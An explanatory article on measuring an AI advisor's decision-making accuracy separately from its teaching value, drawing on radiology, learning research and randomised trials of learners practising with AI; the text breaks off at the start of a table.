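# Separating an AI advisor's teaching value from its decision-making accuracy

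## What is the difference between an AI that advises well and one that teaches well?

An AI advisor helps a person make a decision but leaves the final decision to that person. For example, some radiologists use detection software that marks spots that may be abnormal on a mammogram or chest scan. The radiologist looks at the marks and the image, then writes the report. The software advises well if it makes that report more likely to be right, and it teaches well if using it makes the radiologist better at reading scans later without it. A system can do either without the other, and it can also make the radiologist worse at reading scans alone.

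Three numbers describe the case. Advisor accuracy is the share of the software's own recommendations that are correct, a recommendation in this case being a mark on the image. Aided accuracy is the share of correct decisions the radiologist makes with the marks on the screen. Unaided accuracy is the share the radiologist gets right on new scans without them. (Real tests of scan reading split accuracy into sensitivity, the chance of flagging a diseased patient, and specificity, the chance of clearing a healthy one, because a reader who flagged everybody would never miss a tumour. A single percentage hides that split but carries the idea.)

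Regulators already measure the advisor's accuracy separately from the doctor's. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US agency that reviews such software before sale, uses one procedure to score the software on its own and another to test doctors using it. For the second, it recommends that a group of doctors read cases both with and without the software's marks. If the software runs during the reading, each doctor reads in separate sessions at least four weeks apart, so that they are less likely to remember the cases. Comparing the two sets of readings shows what the marks add at the time of reading. Measuring how a year of working with the marks changes a doctor's own ability to read cases requires a separate study.

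A doctor's accuracy with an AI advisor can differ from the advisor's own accuracy, because the doctor decides how to use its advice. The FDA lists several factors that can alter the result, including when the software's marks appear, how many there are and whether the doctor knows which abnormalities the software looks for. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds that the same recommendation may help a doctor deliberate, be ignored, or end the search for a diagnosis too soon. Suppose the software is right on 90 of 100 scans. A radiologist who accepts every recommendation is also right on 90. One who accepts all the good recommendations and corrects half of the bad ones is right on 95, and one who rejects 20 good ones and corrects no bad ones is right on 70. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance.

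Teaching value is the change in later unaided accuracy caused by using the advisor, relative to a stated alternative. A trainee who reads thousands of scans in a year will probably improve regardless of the software they use, so a rise in accuracy from January to December is weak evidence of the software's effect. A better test is to compare the trainee with similar trainees who spent the year differently. What those trainees did instead is the comparator, and the choice of comparator can change whether the advisor appears to teach well.

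Trattner (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for testing tools that help people judge online claims. In the example, people later score 70% on their own after practising with the AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after spending the same time on something unrelated. The AI's teaching value is zero compared with ordinary practice, but plus 10 points compared with no practice. Reporting only the zero would give the false impression that users had learned nothing.

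Trattner also requires that the person take the later test without the advisor or any equivalent AI. The cases must be new, since a person may remember the answer to an old one. Some time must also pass, or the test may pick up a short-lived effect. The last two conditions match the distinction in Pan and Bjork's *Mental Model of Human Learning* (2020) between retention, which is keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer, which is applying it in situations unlike those of the training.

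### Four possible advisors

An advisor can be both accurate and instructive. For example, scan software could be right nearly every time and still teach. After the trainee has read the scan, the software would show its mark and the feature that distinguishes a harmless cyst from a tumour.

A pocket calculator gives accurate answers but doesn't teach its user how to find them. Someone who has pressed the square root key a thousand times is no better at finding a root by hand.

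An inaccurate advisor can still teach well. For example, a program for medical students might propose a diagnosis for each practice case and be wrong two times in five. The student must argue for or against the proposal before seeing the biopsy result. Nobody should follow this program with a real patient, but every session exercises the judgment the student will need. The program can be wrong this often and still be instructive because much of the teaching comes from the arguing and the biopsy result. Without the biopsy result, the program might just pass on its mistakes.

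A chatbot that invents drug interactions and gives a fluent explanation for each one is neither accurate nor instructive. Its user makes a bad decision and also learns a bad rule to use in later ones.

Some evidence from human advisors suggests that being good at a task and giving useful advice about it are separate abilities. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson had 8,693 adults play a game after receiving advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. Recipients believed it had helped more, although nobody had told them how well their advisors played. The best players had given more advice, and recipients apparently mistook quantity for quality. The British Psychological Society, in an account of the work, notes that the researchers did not look at the longer term, and that people with time to absorb a long list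 of good suggestions might have done better. The study is therefore evidence against using an advisor's own score to measure the worth of its advice, at least in simple games and over short periods, but it does not show that expertise is useless to a teacher.

Two invented advisors, X and Y, make the conflict easier to see. The figures are invented too.

| Invented advisor | Aided accuracy | Later unaided accuracy |
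|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% |
| Y | 85% | 80% |

A hospital will find X better by 10 points if it tests its doctors with the advisor switched on, but Y better by 20 if it waits, switches the advisor off and tests them on new scans. Both results are correct. Which advisor the hospital should buy depends on how often its doctors will have to decide alone and how serious their errors would be when they do.

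The 35-point drop when X is removed does not show that its users lost skill, since they may have started at 50% and improved. X's teaching value is minus 20 points relative to Y, but neither advisor's teaching value relative to practice without AI can be calculated from the table. If doctors who practised alone reached 85%, both X and Y held their users back, and if those doctors reached 55%, both helped.

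### Why good results during practice can mislead

Psychologists have been producing reversals like the opposite rankings of X and Y for decades, without any AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of that work, defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or just after training, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Under these definitions, aided accuracy is a kind of performance, while teaching value concerns learning.

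In one experiment in the review, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped solids. Some people finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next, while others worked on the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group did better a week later.

Physical guidance is perhaps a closer analogy to AI advice. In a 1968 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned to follow a target with a joystick, some of them with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. Earlier studies had found that guidance helped, but they had tested people after very short delays, so they provided little evidence about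 long-term learning.

Part of the explanation seems to be that recalling an answer strengthens the memory of it. Roediger and Karpicke asked some people to read a passage twice and others to read it once and then recall what they could. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the people who had practiced recall remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had received no feedback and had recalled only about 70% of the passage. Even a wrong attempt can help. People who guess wrong when asked which word goes with "whale" remember the correct partner ("mammal") better than people who only read the pair. This makes it somewhat more plausible that an inaccurate advisor could still teach well, provided the person does learn the right answer.

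The later advantage is sometimes small. In one word-list experiment, repeated study beat repeated testing by 50% to 28% after five minutes, but two days later testing led by 25% to 23%. No one could have predicted from the early scores that the 22-point lead would disappear. These findings don't establish how a given AI advisor will affect its users, since moving a joystick is very different from marking a scan. They do mean that a high score during supported practice cannot replace a later test.

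A user's report of having learned a lot from an advisor is weak evidence of teaching value, because people tend to mistake ease during practice for progress. In a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students judged cramming study into one block more effective than spacing it out, although a century of experiments has found the opposite.

People can hand the effort of recalling information and working things out to an AI advisor, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as using physical action to change a task's information-processing demands and so reduce mental load. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Writers on AI use the term more broadly for handing mental work to an outside aid.

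Offloading is often sensible. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) point out that it can free a medical learner's working memory for harder parts of the job, but they worry about learners handing over clinical reasoning itself. It therefore matters whether an advisor takes over the step the user is meant to be learning. Software that names the disease before a medical student has thought about the symptoms might harm the student's diagnostic skill, but spelling software does not. Greengrass describes a further stage, metacognitive offloading, in which doctors also stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the AI's output fits the patient.

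### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. The classic account, "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), concerns industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, if it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires cognitive skill. A later summary of the paper, *Ironies of automation* (Colyer, 2020), explains that physical skills decay without use, so an operator who only monitors will be out of practice when an emergency comes. A radiologist with twenty years' experience who comes to depend on the marks could end up in the same position.

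A trainee who has had the AI's marks from the first day may never acquire the skill, rather than acquire it and then lose it. Medical educators call this "never-skilling". A 2025 review, *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, uses "upskilling inhibition" for something slightly different, the loss of opportunities to acquire skill.

A person may also learn a wrong rule. This is usually called "mis-skilling", which the University of Wisconsin's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) describes as "learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools". If the scan software regularly fails to mark one faint type of tumour, for example, a trainee who learns from its marks may come to think that pattern is harmless, and may still think so after the hospital has replaced the software.

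Each of these harms needs its own evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher must know how well the same people did earlier on cases of comparable difficulty. To show that an advisor kept people from acquiring a skill, the researcher needs a comparison group who learned some other way. If people who used the advisor score lower than people who practised without AI, both groups may still have improved, so, as Trattner stresses, the gap does not prove that anyone lost a skill. A wrong rule can go undetected in both comparisons. If it affects one scan in fifty, average accuracy will barely change, so the researcher has to look at which cases people get wrong.

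### What a person needs in order to check an AI

These distinctions matter for human oversight of AI, in which a person reviews a system's output and can correct or reject it. Reviewers need some judgment that doesn't come from the advisor, because otherwise their agreement adds no information and they miss every error the advisor makes.

The advisor's explanation of a recommendation does not automatically supply that judgment. Greengrass notes that an opaque system produces its explanation as a separate output, which may not faithfully represent the computation behind the recommendation. The doctor then has to check both the recommendation and the explanation. A good explanation may still point to evidence the doctor can examine directly, if the doctor knows enough to do so.

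Even experts can struggle with this. The company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, arguing that radiologists readily detect changes in such software that affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (2026) that the agency rejected this argument. In screening mammography, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy, so even someone skilled at reading images sometimes needs a laboratory result as an independent check.

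A reviewer can also catch an advisor's errors without being more accurate overall. A radiologist with 80% unaided accuracy can catch errors made by software that is right 95% of the time, provided the two misread different scans and the radiologist can tell when to keep their own reading. A radiologist who learned to read scans only from that software's marks is more likely to misread the same scans as the software.

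## How can the two be measured separately?

Two comparisons separate what an advisor adds to decisions now from what it teaches. The first tests people with and without the advisor at a single moment. In the second, people practise in different ways and are all tested some time later without the advisor.

Before today's AI, Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* separated effects "with" computers, the better work people do in partnership with a machine, from effects "of" computers, the lasting abilities they gain from working with one. Trattner's framework, which concerns online claims, gives each comparison a name and a formula, and the same subtractions work for scan software.

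### Two formulas

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is teaching value with the conditions of the test spelled out. Let U(c) be the later unaided accuracy of people who practised in way c, and U(k) that of people who did the comparator activity k. Then:

ETE = U(c) − U(k)

Everything except the practice has to match between the groups, including the kind of people, the new items, the delay before the test and the resources allowed during it. A test that allows web search measures a different ability from a closed-book test, though both are unaided if nobody has the AI or an equivalent. No one can spend the same month both with and without the AI, so researchers assign people at random and compare group averages. A person who was given the AI and ignored it still counts in the AI group.

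Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) looks at one moment, soon after practice. Let A(c) be accuracy with the tool switched on, and N(c) the accuracy of people with the same practice history and the tool switched off. Then:

TRC = A(c) − N(c)

TRC is aided accuracy minus unaided accuracy on the same day. It can't show whether anyone has lost a skill, although its name suggests damage, because the formula contains no earlier score. Suppose one group of radiologists, working without software, improved from reading 50% of scans correctly in January to 70% in December, while another group fell from 90% to 70%. If the software raises both groups to 90% in December, both have a TRC of 20 points despite the opposite changes in their skill.

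A software update that makes the marks more accurate could raise the TRC without changing what any radiologist knows. Trattner admits that the label is awkward, keeps it for continuity, and advises researchers to report both averages along with the difference. The TRC can also be negative if the tool makes people's decisions worse.

### How the comparator changes the verdict

Trattner's hypothetical example from the previous section (70% after practice with the AI, 70% after practice without it, 60% after an unrelated activity) also has a TRC of 20 points.

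| Comparator | ETE | TRC | Trattner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | 0 | +20 | Verification on loan |
| Unrelated activity | +10 | +20 | Capability gain, with a current benefit from the tool |

"On loan" means that people judge better while they have the tool but later do no better on their own than they would have after ordinary practice. Both rows describe the same tool and users. A school deciding whether to replace exercises with the AI needs the top row. The bottom row is more useful to a news site whose readers would otherwise not practise.

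If practice without AI had led to 78% instead of 70%, the ETE against practice would be minus 8, and the ETE against the unrelated activity would still be plus 10. The AI's users would have learned something, but less than they would have by practicing without it. A classroom trial that compared AI use only with ordinary practice would detect this shortfall but would not show that the AI's users had learned anything.

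### The protocol

Trattner's protocol starts with a baseline test without AI. Researchers then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

- **Answer-first AI:** people see the system's verdict and explanation before they record a judgment.
- **Evidence-first AI:** people see the evidence and must commit to a judgment before the same verdict and explanation appear.
- **Active practice:** people check comparable claims without AI, using the same other sources.
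- **No additional practice:** people spend the same time on something unrelated.

Soon after practice, the AI groups judge new claims with the tool randomly switched on or off, which gives the TRC. After 7 to 14 days, everyone judges another set of new claims without the tool, which gives the ETE. The TRC test gives participants a little extra practice, so Trattner suggests that a random part of each group skip it if the groups are large enough. A one-week test can't establish effects over months, and tools for schools or professionals need longer follow-ups.

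Each stage needs its own claims, ideally rotated between people so that no stage always gets the easy ones. Trattner also grades claims by how new they are. A near claim resembles the practice claims in subject and type of evidence, while a far claim is about another subject but can be checked with the same strategy. Someone who practised on health claims might do well on new health claims and badly on political ones.

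The delay matters because the advantage of recalling material over rereading it, which Roediger and Karpicke's experiment showed, tends to grow with time. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review for medical educators, reports that advantage as 0.41 standard deviations within a day and 0.69 after longer delays.

Trattner's own study of health claims missed these targets. In it, 552 US adults practised on ten claims with answer-first AI, with evidence-first AI or with sources alone, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. Soon after practice, the answer-first group got 88.6% right with the tool and 69.2% without it. Tiredness or practice could have contributed to this 19-point gap, so it may not be a clean TRC, because everyone had the tool for the first four claims and lost it for the last four. The study also had no group without practice, so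 it could not show whether anyone had learned in absolute terms.

### When zero means zero

The "on loan" verdict depends on an ETE of zero, but failing to find a difference does not show that the ETE is zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out that researchers often make this mistake. They can avoid it by deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger.

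Suppose the researchers choose a margin of 5 points either way. If the 90% confidence interval for the ETE runs from −3 to +4, it lies inside the margin, so the two kinds of practice count as equivalent. If it runs from −9 to +6, an ordinary significance test shows no effect, but the AI might still have lowered its users' scores by 9 points. Trattner calls such a result unresolved. The comparison between the answer-first and evidence-first groups in the health-claims study was unresolved even with hundreds of participants.

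Narrower margins require larger samples. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a later paper that models how people learn from checking an AI, estimates from simulations that a 2-point margin would need about 530 people in each group and a 1-point margin about 2,100. Most claims that an AI "does no harm" to learning will therefore have to rely on fairly wide margins.

Dropouts can make an AI look harmful when it has no effect. Say an AI group and a no-AI group each have 50 strong people who score 80% and 50 weak ones who score 40%, so both average 60%. If half of the weak people in the no-AI group drop out before the test, that group's average rises to 67%, and the AI appears to have lowered its users' scores by 7 points. Something similar may have happened in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), where more people seem to have left the control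 group. The paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the gap.

Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but dropout can still make them differ by the end. Trattner aims to estimate the average effect on everyone originally assigned, including people who never came back. Researchers have to report how many people left each group, estimate the missing scores under stated assumptions, and show how much the conclusion changes if those assumptions are wrong.

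### Why the test advisor has to make mistakes

Many experiments use a simulated AI that is always right, which keeps the quality of advice constant. Trattner's health-claims study did this, as did Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Wu's team gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, some participants could accept a small penalty to have the AI reveal one object's position. Everyone then solved puzzles without the AI.

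Wu and colleagues predicted people's final speed (correct objects per minute) from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 on average for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for the others. People chose whether to ask for help, so the gap may partly reflect who asked. Randomly assigning people to cheap, expensive or no help gave weaker evidence in the same direction. The groups ended up equally accurate, so a test of unaided accuracy alone would have missed that those offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who never had the AI.

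Since this AI never made a mistake, the experiment could not show whether its users would notice a wrong answer. Someone who accepts every answer and someone who carefully checks each one both do well when the advisor is right, and their results differ only when it is wrong.

Correct and incorrect advice can change people's accuracy by different amounts. Trattner cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and incorrect advice lowered it by about 15. If those figures held at every error rate, an advisor that was always right would add 25 points, one that was right 80% of the time would add 17, and one that was right half the time would add 5. An advisor that was right less than about 38% of the time would lower accuracy overall, though people would probably stop following one that bad, so the real numbers would differ. A trial with a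 perfect advisor measures only the gain from correct advice.

Using a real, fallible system creates another difficulty, because it probably errs most on hard cases, where people also do badly by themselves. If users get such a case wrong, the researcher can't tell whether the advice misled them or the case was too hard. Trattner therefore recommends varying the correctness of advice independently of case difficulty and interface design, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

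People's beliefs about an advisor may matter as well as what it does. Trattner proposes comparing three advisors: one that is always right and described that way, one that is always right but described as making errors, and one that makes errors at the stated rate. The first two give identical advice, so comparing them shows the effect of suspicion alone.

### Advisor accuracy does not fix aided accuracy

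People can make worse decisions with a more accurate advisor, even while they are using it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and could then change their answer. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials.

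Each participant worked with one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure this sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

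| Advisor accuracy | Sensitivity of its confidence | Accuracy before advice | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the 55% advisor did 11 points better than people with the 66% advisor whose confidence was uninformative. Someone who is right 57% of the time on their own and cannot tell the advisor's good answers from its bad ones can do little better than follow it every time and score 66%. If the advisor's confidence is informative, they can do better by following it when it is confident and keeping their own answer when it isn't.

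If the confidence score were perfect, a person using the 55% advisor would be right on the 55% of trials when the advisor was right. Assuming the two made unrelated errors, the person would also be right on 57% of the rest, for a total of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%. Li and Steyvers derive a formula that allows for imperfect confidence. In it, the person follows the advisor when its confidence is above a switch point, the level at which the two are equally likely to be right. For these figures the formula gives about 78%, which is what people achieved.

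The advantage disappears if the person is almost always wrong without the advisor, because they should then follow it every time, and only its accuracy affects the result.

Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so each average could easily be off by three or four points. That error is too small to explain the 11-point gap, but we can conclude little from the tie at 78%, and by the formula, the 66% advisor comes out ahead there, at about 82%. Users also had an advantage that hospitals rarely offer, because they learned the right answer after every trial and could work out what the confidence scores meant.

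A larger study found a similar result. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI was confident and right or hesitant and wrong, but by only 2 points where it was confident and wrong or hesitant and right. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of this gap.

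Neither experiment tested people later without the AI, so neither measures teaching value. A benchmark without human learners cannot measure even aided accuracy.

### A checklist for reading a study

The answers to four questions determine most of what a study can show. We can apply them to an experiment by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among the more educated. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without the AI. Having used it earlier raised those scores by 0.17 standard deviations among the less educated and by a statistically uncertain 0.07 among the more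 educated.

- **Did people take the later test without the tool?** Yes. If they had kept it, the study would have measured only aided accuracy.
- **Were the items new?** No. The questions concerned the same business problem, so people may have remembered the AI's diagnosis without being any better at making one. Cruces and colleagues call the result "carry over rather than learning" for this reason.
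- **How long was the delay?** There was none. The 0.17 might have grown, shrunk or vanished by the following week.
- **What did the comparison group do?** They did the same task without AI. The result therefore compares AI use with ordinary practice, and can't show how much either group gained over people who did nothing.

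## Do learners who practise with AI do better or worse on their own?

In some randomised trials, people who practised with AI later did worse on their own than people who had practised without it. In others, they did better or about the same.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared their own trial with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. The estimates ranged from losses to much larger gains, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

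### Trials in which AI users fell behind

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tools on nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, teachers went over a topic with the class, each classroom practised it in a randomly assigned way, and everyone then took a test. They did this four times, with a new topic and 90 minutes of practice each time.

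Some classrooms practised with a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, and others with a guided tutor that included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbook and notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works.

Practice grades were 48% higher with the chatbot than with the textbook, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the test, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group's grades were 17% lower than the textbook group's, and the tutor group's were about the same. These are relative changes. If the textbook group had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, the chatbot group would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 on the test, and the tutor group 91 and about 40.

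Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the tutor group did not do significantly better than the textbook group on the test either. The tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the trial provides no evidence that the tutor taught more than a textbook.

Some people do poorly after practising with AI because they stop trying, not necessarily because they know less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem's solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. The second experiment repeated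 this with better controls, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

| Experiment | Solved alone after AI practice | Solved alone after practice without AI | Skipped after AI practice | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could reach three with the AI's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before practice and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. It was still statistically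 significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

In each experiment, skipped problems account for roughly half the gap. In the first, AI users' solve rate was 17 points lower and their skip rate was 9 points higher, so wrong answers account for the other 8 points. Some people may have skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway, so this is only a rough split between lost skill and lost persistence. Participants received a flat fee and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone annoyed at losing the assistant had little reason to keep going. That person might have done better the next morning, but the researchers only tested people immediately.

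The paper suggests two reasons why people might give up, but the experiments tested neither. After people get answers in seconds, unaided work may feel slower than it used to. They may also never discover what they can do alone, because they have not had to struggle.

Programmers who learned a new tool with AI also understood it less well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted half averaged 50% and the others 67%.

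The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI did not. The developers without AI may have learned more because they ran into more errors and had to work out the causes. They typically ran into three, while the typical AI user ran into one. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

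In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Participants in the fractions experiments were only asked not to use AI, so some of their "unaided" scores may be too high.

### Trials in which AI users gained or kept level

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT open, though only about two-thirds of them sent it a message. The other half had the web and the college library. On a test without AI, the students who had not been allowed to use it for the essay got 56% right, and access to AI added almost 7 points.

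A week later, on new questions, the advantage was 5 points. The immediate and later gains both equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out. AI users broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is much less likely to explain a gain on a different test a week later.

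The results for essays were the opposite of those in the mathematics classrooms. While students had access to AI, it barely changed the quality of their essays. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, former AI users scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and 0.26 higher for relevance to the question. Their overall quality rating was also higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

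Practising with AI can help learners even when the AI does most of the rewriting. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from examples*, taught 2,238 adults five principles of clear writing. One group then practised on a bad cover letter with an AI tool that immediately rewrote it according to the principles, a second group rewrote the letter alone, and a third did not practise. When everyone then rewrote another letter without AI, the AI group beat the solo group by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 the next day. The AI group had spent slightly less time practising than the solo group and typed only about a quarter as much.

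In a further experiment, some people only read an AI-written letter and could not edit it. They did as well as people who had practised with the tool. The benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing a good example, and a printed collection of model letters might have helped as much.

The size of the benefit depends on who judges it. GPT-4o graded the letters using the same five principles the AI tool had applied, so people could raise their scores by imitating the tool's style. Human readers saw pairs of letters from different groups and chose the one more likely to win an interview. Letters from the AI group won 54% of these comparisons and letters from the solo group won 50%, a small but real difference.

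Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, found that AI help made no detectable difference to learning. Their participants played a game in which they had to intercept moving targets, worth different numbers of points, before the targets escaped. An AI suggested the best moves, and the researchers varied when people received its suggestions. As with the guided tutor, the result does not show that the effect is zero.

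### How much help, and who controls it

How much each piece of help reveals can matter. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people ordering puzzles like those in the experiment described earlier on the price of help. For a small penalty, one group could have an AI reveal the position of one of the six objects, and a second group could have it reveal the positions of three. A third group had no AI. The AI was always right, and everyone saw the correct solution after each puzzle.

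People who could reveal three positions worked more efficiently while they had the help, and later did about as well alone as the group without AI. Those who could reveal only one gained nothing at the time and then did somewhat worse alone, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.08). Revealing one position rarely made a puzzle much easier, and sometimes it only repeated information already in the clues. Asking for it may have broken people's concentration without helping them much.

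Results in the three-position group differed by starting skill. On the final puzzles, participants who had started out strong placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.8 for strong participants without AI. Those who had started out weak placed 2.6, compared with 3.4 without AI, and had asked for help sooner and more often than the strong participants. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that students with the lowest admissions-test scores gained almost nothing from AI, while those in the next-to-highest quarter gained 0.40 standard deviations. Unrestricted access may therefore widen existing gaps, though both comparisons involve small groups.

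Heavy users also did worse in the puzzle experiment. People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later took 116 seconds per puzzle, against 78 for people who had never asked but had started at a similar level. They also placed fewer objects correctly (4.2 against 5.0). Light users did about as well as people who had never asked and had started at a similar level to them. But people chose how often to ask, and boredom with the puzzles might have led some of them both to ask more and to learn less.

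In the later experiment by Wu and colleagues, which varied the price of help, the number of requests turned out to matter less than what people did before making them. The researchers estimated each person's underlying skill from their speed and accuracy, then modelled how it changed:

expected change in skill = a + b × (initial skill) + c × (solo share)

Solo share is the fraction of working time a person spent thinking independently before asking for help. Its estimated coefficient, c, was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246 that only just excludes zero. People with a higher solo share therefore tended to improve more. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero. They calculated that one extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers on the final test. They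 did not randomise how long people thought before asking.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers involved, describes a trial in which more than 200 chess students trained for 12 weeks. All of them received AI tips at key moments, and a randomly assigned half could also press a button for help whenever they liked. The students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%.

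The help button improved students' play during training games, but they played 24% fewer games, and many said afterwards that using the button had made training less rewarding. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last. Most of the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach, while help with very easy or far too difficult positions did little harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained weeks after training ended, the longest-lasting harm in any of these trials.

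In the chess trial, learners given rationed AI help learned more than those who could get it on demand. Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show whether either learned more than it would have from 12 weeks of ordinary training.

The chess students knew that the button was bad for them but pressed it anyway. People in other studies misjudged the effects of AI. Before the cover-letter trial, Lira and colleagues described the design to 150 people, and 65% of them wrongly ranked practising alone above practising with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had not used AI overestimated its benefit. They guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the measured effect, while students who had used it guessed 4 points.

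### Why the trials disagree

Even a highly accurate AI advisor can have negative teaching value. The AI in the fractions experiments had the right answers, and the one in the puzzle experiments never made a mistake, yet some of their users fell behind.

Differences between AI models don't explain the disagreement either. Shen and Tamkin's developers and Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates all used GPT-4o, but the two studies had opposite results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found no significant difference in outcomes between versions of ChatGPT.

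The timing of the tests does not seem to explain why the results differ. Older research on practice found that help often looks good at first and bad later, but the AI trials do not follow that pattern. The programmers and the people solving fractions did worse on immediate tests, while the undergraduates did better both immediately and a week later. Immediate tests can still overstate lasting harm. If people give up because they have just lost a tool, their scores might recover after a break, and neither of the two studies that found immediate harm in adults tested them again.

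#### Asking for answers or asking for explanations

A more promising explanation is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things and fail to learn when they ask it for answers. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their developers and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
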